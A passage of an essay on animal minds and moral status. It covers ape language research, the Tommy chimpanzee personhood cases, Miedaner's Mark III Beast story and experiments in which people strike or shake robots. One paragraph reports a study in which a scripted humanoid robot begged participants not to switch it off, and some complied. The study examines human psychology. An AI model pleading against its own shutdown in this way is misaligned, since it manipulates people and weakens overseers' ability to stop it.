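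This shows that a subject can arrange the chips correctly without treating them as language, so correct arrangements alone are poor evidence of understanding. But it does not show that Sarah was solving puzzles. The students already had a language and had no reason to treat the chips as another one, whereas the chips were Sarah's main way of asking for things. Premack also had some evidence that a chip stood for something in her mind. Her word for apple was a blue triangle, and when he asked her to describe the triangle, she chose the chips for "red" and "round". An animal that regarded the triangle only as a means of getting fruit would have had no obvious reason to choose those chips.

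Even if the trainer's translation is wrong, a sign can still mean something to the animal. In *Language in the Chimpanzee*, written before the Nim results, Terrace and Bever noted that Nim would sign "hug" after doing something wrong, such as biting too hard. They thought this sign, like Washoe's "sorry", might be a request for reassurance rather than a description of an emotion. If so, it is weak evidence that Nim had a word for what he felt, but still quite good evidence that he felt something, since an animal with no worries would not need reassuring. "Happy Martha" could be a similar case.

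### Kanzi, and calls in the wild

The best evidence that an ape can understand sentences comes from Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up keyboard symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother. In *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) gave Kanzi and a two-year-old girl named Alia 660 spoken requests, many of them deliberately odd so that neither could guess the answer from habit. Kanzi carried out 72% correctly and Alia 66%. The speaker stayed out of sight for most of the trials, which made prompting much less likely, and Kanzi did no worse on these. He could often tell a request to pour the Coke in the lemonade from the reverse, so he was using word order.

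Kanzi struggled, however, with requests involving two objects joined by "and". Robert Truswell (2017) reanalyzed the same data in *Dendrophobia in Bonobo Comprehension of Spoken English* and found that Kanzi got only about a fifth of these requests right, while Alia got about two-thirds. Kanzi tended to deal with one object and ignore the other. Truswell's explanation is that Kanzi could use word order but could not group words into phrases, which is a large part of grammar.

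Kanzi's messages were short and nearly all requests, so he understood far more than he could express. If Martha was like him, Belinsky may have been too cautious in telling Hunt to stick to key words and short verbs.

Belinsky's complaint that hand signs bypass an ape's natural calls looks stronger now than it did in 1977. Mélissa Berthet and colleagues (2025), in *Extensive Compositionality in the Bonobo Communication System*, analysed 700 recordings of wild bonobos, noting about 300 features of the situation each time. They estimated each call's meaning from the situations in which the bonobos used it, then checked whether the meaning of a pair of calls depended on the meanings of its parts. They found four kinds of combination in which it did. In three of those, one call modified the other, as "bad" does in "bad dancer", where it describes the person's dancing and not their character.

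Chimpanzees do something similar. Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Use of Chimpanzee Call Combinations Promotes Meaning Expansion*, studied sixteen two-call combinations in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. Some pairs added two meanings together, some narrowed the meaning of an ambiguous call, and others seemed to mean something new, roughly as idioms do. Both teams inferred meaning mainly from the circumstances in which the apes called, so it is less clear what a listening ape understands by a combination. These are also mostly pairs of calls, far short of a system in which a speaker can keep building longer expressions.

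Trained apes can learn a few hundred symbols and combine them in short strings, with some preferences about order. Kanzi could follow many simple spoken sentences, but there is still no good evidence that an ape can use grammar to produce sentences.

Asking questions seems to be even harder for apes. Sarah learned a chip that worked as a question mark and answered many questions that used it, but she did not make a habit of asking her own. Lana once asked her trainer for the name of a box that had sweets in it, then used the name to request the box. This was a real request for information, though she had an obvious reward to gain. Apes can probably notice ignorance in general, so a failure to notice it is unlikely to explain the difficulty. Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos Point More for Ignorant Than Knowledgeable Social Partners*, found that three bonobos, including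 Kanzi, pointed to hidden food sooner and more often when their human partner had not seen where it went. But no ape is known to have asked for a reason, so a genuine "why" from Martha would be less realistic than anything else she says.

Martha's implant is the least realistic part of the science, although speech implants now exist. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who could barely speak because of motor neurone disease. Their system detected the speech sounds he was trying to make and turned them into text, with about 97% of the words correct from a vocabulary of 125,000. It works because he already knows English and is trying to say particular words. An animal without language makes no such attempts for a decoder to detect. Martha could perhaps learn to produce seven-electrode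 patterns through feedback, since Eberhard Fetz showed in 1969 that monkeys can learn to raise the activity of a single brain cell for food. The implant would then work like a keyboard she could use without her hands. She might be able to use symbols more quickly than Lana did, but she would still have to learn what they mean and how to combine them.

### Tommy and Kiko in court

In December 2013 a real court had to consider what a chimpanzee's mind entitles it to. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that brings lawsuits for animals, filed a petition in New York for Tommy, a chimpanzee in his thirties. According to Famous Trials' *Animal Rights on Trial (2013-2020)*, the organisation's founder, Steven Wise, had found Tommy alone in a steel mesh cage near Gloversville, watching a nature programme on a portable television. The organisation soon filed another petition for Kiko,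 who lived in a cage in Niagara Falls. It asked for habeas corpus, an old procedure by which a court can make whoever is holding a person justify the detention, and wanted the court to move the animals to a sanctuary.

Neither owner was accused of breaking animal welfare law, so the case could not rest on cruelty. Shmuely (2026), in *Simian Selves*, places it at the end of a long change in the grounds for protecting animals. The first British protection laws, in the nineteenth century, dealt with pain. From the 1970s, scientists and philosophers increasingly based their arguments on animals' minds, and Wise, in his petitions, made having a self a ground for liberty. Belinsky's view fits the older approach, and it would be hard to object to a truly painless killing under a law that covered only suffering.

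The best-known evidence that chimpanzees have a self was the mirror test, which Gordon Gallup published in 1970. He gave four wild-born chimpanzees ten days to get used to a mirror, anaesthetised them, and put red dye above an eyebrow and behind an ear, where they couldn't see or feel it. When they woke up and looked in the mirror, they paid attention to the marks. The expert statements in Tommy's case relied a good deal on this test. The primatologist Christophe Boesch, for example, argued that chimpanzees understand that they exist through time.

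Nobody seems to have given Tommy himself a mirror test. The lawyers relied on evidence about chimpanzees in general, but Shmuely points out that Gallup also found that chimpanzees raised in isolation did not recognise themselves. If a court required a captive animal to prove it has a self, solitary confinement could leave it unable to do so.

Language was only a small part of the evidence the judges listed in the New York Appellate Division's *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., on behalf of Tommy* (2017). The list included evidence that chimpanzees plan, deceive rivals, use tools, care for orphans, guard weaker companions when crossing roads, and communicate about the past and future by pointing or signing. This is a much broader case than Hunt makes for Martha, and it doesn't depend on Terrace being wrong about grammar.

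In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014), the New York Appellate Division did not dispute that chimpanzees have these abilities, but held that they were not enough for legal rights. The court reasoned that society grants rights in exchange for duties, which chimpanzees cannot bear. It added that the law already forbade torturing animals or killing them without justification, and that the legislature could protect them further. To the objection that babies have rights but no duties, the court replied in a footnote that human beings collectively can bear legal responsibility.

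In 2017 another panel rejected the renewed petitions, mainly because they repeated earlier ones without relevant new grounds, but also on the merits. The judges noted that a chimpanzee charged with a crime could not be fit to stand trial, and that infants and comatose people are still "members of the human community." One of the five judges was coincidentally named Feinman, like the judge who gives Martha her banana in the story.

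Seventeen philosophers then tried to persuade the state's highest court to change its position. In *Proposed Brief by Amici Curiae Philosophers in Support of the Petitioner-Appellant*, Andrews, Comstock and colleagues (2018) distinguished four ideas of what makes someone a person. They rejected species membership as arbitrary, because evolution leaves no essence that all humans share and no other animal has. They argued that a social contract cannot create persons, because there must already be persons to agree to it. If community membership counts, they argued, Tommy and Kiko qualify because people have brought them into human society and made them dependent on it. If capacities count, they argued, chimpanzees qualify because they are autonomous, meaning that they act intentionally, on adequate information, and can do so free of controlling influences.

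The argument about babies and duties is the strongest part of the brief. Other parts are less convincing. The community argument would make many dogs persons too. Some of the philosophers might accept that, but it would alarm a court. The philosophers also wrote that the judges had not disputed that autonomy is sufficient for personhood. This reading is generous, since the 2014 court had also required the ability to bear duties.

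In *Chimpanzee Rights*, the book by Andrews, Comstock and colleagues that grew out of the brief, some of the philosophers doubted that "person" was a useful concept at all. They also took seriously the disability scholar Sunaura Taylor's warning that comparing animals with intellectually disabled people can harm both, a risk Belinsky never worries about.

The court refused to hear the appeal in May 2018. One of its judges, Fahey (2018), agreed with the refusal on procedural grounds but thought the lower court's reasoning was wrong (*In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., on Behalf of Tommy*). He argued that because infants cannot bear duties either, the 2017 ruling rested only on the fact that a chimpanzee isn't human. He wrote that denying a chimpanzee any right to liberty treats it as "a thing the value of which consists exclusively in its usefulness to others." Belinsky describes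 Martha in nearly the same way just before he kills her.

Better evidence about the individual animal would probably not have changed the result. The organisation's next well-known client in New York was Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had passed the mirror test herself. Pardo (2023) recounts in *Legal Personhood for Animals* that the trial court accepted that she had complex cognitive abilities and still held that she was not a person. The state's highest court also ruled against her in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022). Pardo, a lawyer who opposes animal personhood, asks why a finding that an animal needs a richer environment should lead to a new legal status rather than a better enclosure. The question is fair in Happy's case but less helpful to Tommy, because his cage was legal.

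An Argentine court decided differently in 2016, when it granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia and ordered her transfer from a zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil. Tommy died in 2022 without reaching a sanctuary. According to Shmuely, the organisation that had sued for his release did not learn of his death until a year later.

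## The companion story about a machine, and experiments on harming robots

Nobody in Tommy's case seriously doubted that a chimpanzee can suffer. The victim in Miedaner's other episode in *The Mind's I* is a small machine on rubber wheels, but the scene is still hard to read without pity.

### The Mark III Beast

"The Soul of the Mark III Beast" comes from chapter 23 of the novel. Jason Hunt, the lawyer who called Belinsky to the stand, is discussing his client, Klane, with Lee Dirksen. Klane thinks of living things, himself included, as complicated machines. Dirksen objects first that animals reproduce, then that they feel. She can break a machine without minding, but she could not kill an animal. At college she caught a mouse, couldn't bear to empty the trap, and buried mouse and trap together. Hunt replies with Klane's theory that people dislike killing an animal because it resists death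 by crying, struggling or looking sad, not because they feel kinship with it.

Hunt takes her to Klane's basement laboratory to try this out. He switches on what looks like a large aluminium beetle with coloured lamps. It wanders across the floor until it finds a wall socket, pushes in two prongs and starts to purr. Hunt holds out a hammer and asks Dirksen to kill it. She protests that it's eating, then swings. The machine backs away with "a shrill noise like a cry of fright", and the hammer lands on a tile dented by earlier blows. She chases the machine for ten minutes but hurts only herself.

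Hunt then suggests that she put down the hammer and pick the machine up. It detects danger only from the steel hammer head, and its program makes it trust unarmed "protoplasm". It lets her lift it, and it is warm and purring. She lays it on its back on a workbench and hits it, which breaks a wheel and flips it upright. As she raises the hammer again, the machine begins to wail like a whimpering baby, and red lubricating fluid spreads beneath it. She drops the hammer and tells Hunt to turn the machine off, but her blow has jammed the switch. The summary in book excerptise stops at her refusal. In the story, Hunt picks up the hammer and destroys the machine while she is asking whether he could fix it instead.

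Hunt says that the machine can sense its own doom, but a few rules would produce everything it does in the scene: look for a socket, back away from steel, purr when held, and wail when damaged.

Miedaner built the two killings on much the same plan.

| | Martha | The Mark III Beast |
|---|---|---|
| Who invites the killing | Hunt, who asks Belinsky to demonstrate | Hunt, who hands Dirksen a hammer |
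| How the victim feeds | Eats a banana and candy that people give her | Draws current from wall sockets |
| What voice it has | English words from a synthesiser | A purr, a shrill noise and a wail |
| What it utters when hurt | "Hurt Martha", then "Why" four times | A wail like a baby's whimper |
| What the reader learns about its insides | A chimpanzee's brain with seven electrodes, and feelings that the narrator vouches for | Motors, batteries and a program, with only Hunt's word for anything more |

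Both victims also trust the wrong person. Martha takes the candy because it comes from Belinsky, and the machine stays still because Dirksen's hands are empty.

The order of the stories matters. A reader who has just pitied Martha can attribute that pity to her brain, her words or her fondness for the judge. A few pages later, Miedaner uses the same means to win the reader's sympathy for a machine far simpler than Martha, and the reader has to wonder what caused the pity for her. If the machine had come first, readers might have seen it as a clever trick and thought only Martha deserved their sympathy.

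### Hofstadter on being manipulated

In his Reflections on pages 113 to 115 of the anthology, Hofstadter starts from Hunt's remark that it isn't always easy to know who or what has feelings. He quickly dismisses reproduction as the mark of a soul, since viruses carry instructions for their own replication and he doubts they have souls. He examines Miedaner's wording, from the "comfortable warmth" of the metal skin to the lights "glowing dolefully". When he gets to the blood-red pool and the whimpering baby, he writes, "Now, really!" But he admits that resenting the manipulation does not remove the pity.

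He thinks people are very selective about whom they pity. Some cannot drown an ant in the sink, while others feed live goldfish to their piranhas. Most people eat meat and would rather not be reminded where it came from. He asks whether the reader would find it easier to destroy a computer that plays good chess or a childhood teddy bear. The bear has nothing going on inside it, but it looks small and innocent. In war, patriotism can stop people from pitying even other human beings.

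Hofstadter says that the souls people see in their cars and typewriters are images in their own minds, and asks why this isn't equally true of the souls they see in friends and family. He leaves the question open, but concludes that "soul" in this story depends on our ability to project one rather than on any clearly defined inner state. He calls this a strange sort of validation of the Turing test as a soul detector.

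"Validation" is an odd word for it. If a machine can pass with a recorded whimper and some red oil, the test mostly measures the tester's reaction. That seems like a good reason to abandon the soul meter he suggested in his commentary on Martha.

### How much the prose does

One could instead attribute the reader's reaction to the wording. A phrase such as "cry of fright" already implies a mind, because the reader can't hear the noise and is told only what it resembles. "It emitted a high tone and reversed two metres" would upset hardly anyone. Miedaner seems aware of this. Dirksen corrects herself after thinking the machine is "eyeing her", and when Hunt calls it "him" she says she can do without the anthropomorphisms, but the wailing still upsets her.

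The Dutch director Piet Hoenderdos adapted the story in *Victim of the Brain* (1988), which combines interviews with Hofstadter and versions of three pieces from the anthology, though not Martha's story. On film, the robot's noises have to be heard rather than described as frightened. One viewer, commenting online in 2010, had expected the effect to be much harder to achieve on screen but was moved anyway. The viewer also noticed equivalents of Miedaner's loaded phrases, such as the music that plays while the robot cries off camera and the slow pan over the wreckage of robots destroyed earlier. The film therefore doesn't cleanly test whether people respond to the machine itself or to how it is presented. A better test would put a person in a room with a real machine and a hammer.

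### Hammers in the laboratory

Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007), in *To kill a mockingbird robot*, did almost exactly this at Eindhoven University of Technology. They used a cheap crawling toy that moves towards light. In the "smart" version, both light sensors worked at full sensitivity, so the robot could follow a torch. In the "stupid" version, one sensor was turned down to its minimum, so the robot moved more or less at random. In an earlier test with a milder difference, sixteen other students had rated the two versions about equally intelligent.

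Each of twenty-five students played with one robot for three minutes. A computer then always announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot at once, before it could pass on its genes to the next generation. The student had to continue until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out.

Students hit the stupid robots 9.6 times on average and the smart ones 3.4 times, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Bartneck and colleagues had expected people to be gentler with a robot that seemed more alive. But they recognized that the number of hits is a poor measure of gentleness when everyone has to kill the robot, because someone who strikes hard needs fewer blows, and a single hard blow might be a mercy killing. They also noticed during the experiment that women and men seemed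 to use the hammer differently, so they added gender to the analysis, which left between five and nine people in each group. Hesitation before the first blow would have been more informative, but they could not measure it because the video camera recorded no sound.

The students' remarks are easier to interpret. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy," and another called the robot innocent. Nearly all of them giggled or laughed while damaging the robots. Still, they damaged all twenty-five, so Dirksen's refusal was not the usual reaction.

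Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, timed how long people hesitated before striking a robot. They asked 101 people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that looks like an insect, with a mallet. The toy moved about beforehand for some participants and lay still for others. Some also read a short text first. In one version, they read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly and easily distracted, and liked the colour red. In another, which gave no name or personality, they read only that "this object" had been around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly since.

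People who read no story hesitated for 3.5 seconds on average. Those who read about Frank hesitated for 5.4 seconds, and those who read about the nameless object for 6.1. Movement made no significant difference overall (4.8 seconds with it, 5.1 without). A story had its largest effect on toys that lay still, raising the average from 2.6 seconds to 6.5.

This tends to support the objection about prose, since a few written sentences made people hesitate longer before striking the toy than lifelike movement did. The story about a nameless object had as much effect as the one about Frank, which suggests that a history may be enough without a personality. The evidence is not strong, however, because the two main comparisons only just reached significance, on one-tailed tests, and Darling and colleagues suspected that a dislike of insects had distorted the results for movement.

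Darling and colleagues found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about compassion for others hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for low scorers, so sympathy was probably at least part of the reason for the delay. People may also have hesitated because they thought the toy was valuable.

For *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) had participants in Glasgow spend about ten minutes with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, drawing it, watching it pretend to play the saxophone, and helping it with a shopping list. The experimenter then gave them a metal mallet, told them to hit the robot hard on the head, and stopped them once they stood up to do it. Of the 65 people interviewed afterwards, 30 said they had needed time to take in the instruction, 25 had worried about the cost, and 18 had been distracted by the mallet, so a few seconds'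 delay can have very little to do with pity.

But some participants also pitied Pepper. Thirty-three described it as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Sixteen felt some connection to it, and nine of these mentioned the shopping list, the task in which Pepper spoke to them. The conversation consisted of scripted questions, such as whether they preferred tea or coffee, and the experimenter chose Pepper's replies from behind a screen. Martha's conversation about cigars is far richer, so it's not surprising that the court warms to her. Even so, 62 of the 65 participants agreed to hit the robot. Many said they didn't want to but thought the experiment required it.

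A 2013 workshop in Geneva is often mentioned alongside these experiments. Groups of people played with Pleo toy dinosaurs and then refused to smash them, until the organisers threatened to destroy every dinosaur unless somebody smashed one. The workshop had no comparison group, and people were refusing in front of an audience, so it offers only anecdotal evidence.

### Robots that cry out

The hammer experiments leave out the wail that finally stops Dirksen. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* (2024) describes doctoral research in which Marieke Wieringa tested something close to it. In some tests, she and her colleagues asked people to shake a robot violently. Some robots were silent, and others made pitiful sounds. People were less willing to shake a robot again if it had seemed to suffer. In another test, participants could shorten a boring task by shaking the robot for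 longer. Most had no trouble shaking a silent robot, but chose the boring task once the robot started making pitiful sounds.

This is the closest laboratory match to Klane's theory, because people gave up something to avoid hearing the robot. Radboud University gives no sample sizes or percentages, so it is unclear how strong the effect was. Some people may also have just found the noise unpleasant, as they might a car alarm. But Wieringa found that people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that seemed distressed, which an unpleasant noise alone would not explain. She worries that companies will exploit this, for example by selling virtual pets that owners have to pay to feed.

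Words can have a similar effect. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018) reports an experiment in which a small humanoid robot begged some participants not to switch it off. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left it on. Martha never gets to make such a plea, but these results suggest that it would have moved some of the people in court even if there had been no mind behind it.

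But a plea does not always work. The same paper describes an earlier experiment based on Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a student increasingly severe electric shocks. The experiment used a robot as the student, and every participant gave it the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the best-known version of Milgram's study, where a human actor pretended to be in pain, 26 of 40 participants did so. Some of the others may have stopped because they believed they were hurting a person, which participants facing a robot presumably did not believe.

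In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) directly measured belief that a robot could feel pain, in two online experiments with 429 and 677 people. Participants read about a robot called George, whose caretaker either oiled its circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. They then rated their agreement that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the second experiment, when the text described George as able to detect and show emotions, the average rating was 2.1 if the caretaker was kind and 2.7 if cruel. When the text gave George no emotional abilities, the averages were 1.3 and 1.6.

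So harm made people slightly more inclined to attribute pain to a machine, even when they had just read that it had no emotional abilities. But all the averages were well below the scale's midpoint of 4, so people on the whole still disagreed that George felt anything. Wieringa and colleagues also found that, once they accounted for the rise in perceived pain, harm lowered people's estimates of George's mind in general. The two effects roughly cancelled out. They suggest that readers may have quickly felt sympathy and then reasoned it away, though they cannot tell from their data whether this happened.

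### Does pity for Martha prove anything?

These results make it easy to build a debunking argument, an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining why we would hold it whether or not it was true. Whimpers, warmth, attempts to flee and a sad history make people pity a machine that feels nothing. Martha's words and her panic over the bear are similar cues that would move us whether or not she felt anything, so our pity is no evidence that she does.

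This is mostly right about pity. Being moved by Martha is a poor way to find out whether she feels anything, though that doesn't show that she feels nothing. The argument would go too far if it also dismissed the cues that prompt the pity. A cry is evidence of feeling to the extent that a creature that feels is more likely to make it than one that doesn't. Klane can install the same wail in any machine he likes, so the wail isn't evidence that the machine feels. But nobody installed a chimpanzee's scream, and in people, at least, sounds like that usually go with fear or pain. Chimpanzees are close relatives of ours with very similar nervous systems.

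Some evidence that chimpanzees have feelings does not depend on their use of words or on anyone's pity. This matters because a stubborn sceptic could dismiss a chimpanzee's scream as only a reflex. Chimpanzees have the same kinds of pain-sensing nerves as people and closely corresponding brain regions, and drugs that relieve human pain work on other mammals too. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a large group of scientists and philosophers signed in 2024, held that there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to mammals.

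The same point applies to Martha's story. Her fright at the crowd and her dash to Belinsky, before he has plugged in the cable, would be decent evidence of feeling even without sound. But any sympathy we feel because of the synthesiser's pleasant voice deserves the same suspicion as sympathy prompted by the machine's whimper.

This also answers Hofstadter's question about friends and family. We do project minds onto them, but a great deal of other evidence also indicates that they have minds, including the fact that they are built as we are. All the other evidence about the Mark III Beast indicates that it has no mind.

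The experiments suggest another reason not to treat pity as a judgment that something has a mind, since people can feel pity without making that judgment. Dirksen knows that the machine is not eyeing her and still cannot hit it again, and several of Pepper's visitors told Riddoch and Cross that they felt bad about hitting something they knew was a machine. If people can be moved by a whimper and still judge that a machine has no mind, then our considered judgment about Martha could be sound even if our pity is easily fooled.

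In a 2025 essay on the moral status of AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a sense of someone "present, looking back", which he gets from people and from some animals, such as a gorilla reaching for a ball. He calls this soul-seeing, the opposite of what the philosopher Stanley Cavell called soul blindness. Carlsmith sets aside whether soul-seeing is accurate and asks what people think they are seeing when they have this sense. It could be consciousness, or whatever we pick out when we explain a thing's behaviour by its beliefs and goals, and he does not choose between them.

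If seeing a soul in something only means believing it has goals, Dirksen may not be entirely wrong about the machine, because it does seek out sockets and avoid hammers. If it means believing there is someone who can be hurt, she is almost certainly wrong about the machine, while the judge is probably right about Martha. The horror that makes Dirksen drop the hammer looks much more like a belief that she is hurting someone.

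Carlsmith also describes a scene from Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* in which a crowd watches robots being destroyed for sport. When a child robot pleads for its life, the announcer tells the crowd not to be fooled by an imitation of human emotions. This is the same debunking argument, and it did not persuade Carlsmith as a viewer. It seemed obvious to him that the robots mattered, although he later realised that the film never establishes that they are conscious. Even if the announcer is right that the pleading is an imitation, the robots could still be conscious.

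Carlsmith does not think we should give everything the benefit of the doubt, because caring for one thing usually means doing less for another. He imagines somebody saving two teddy bears from a fire instead of one child. He also thinks that recognising a mind is not enough to protect it. Slaveholders knew that the people they enslaved were conscious, and many people have told him that they think eating meat is wrong but do it anyway.
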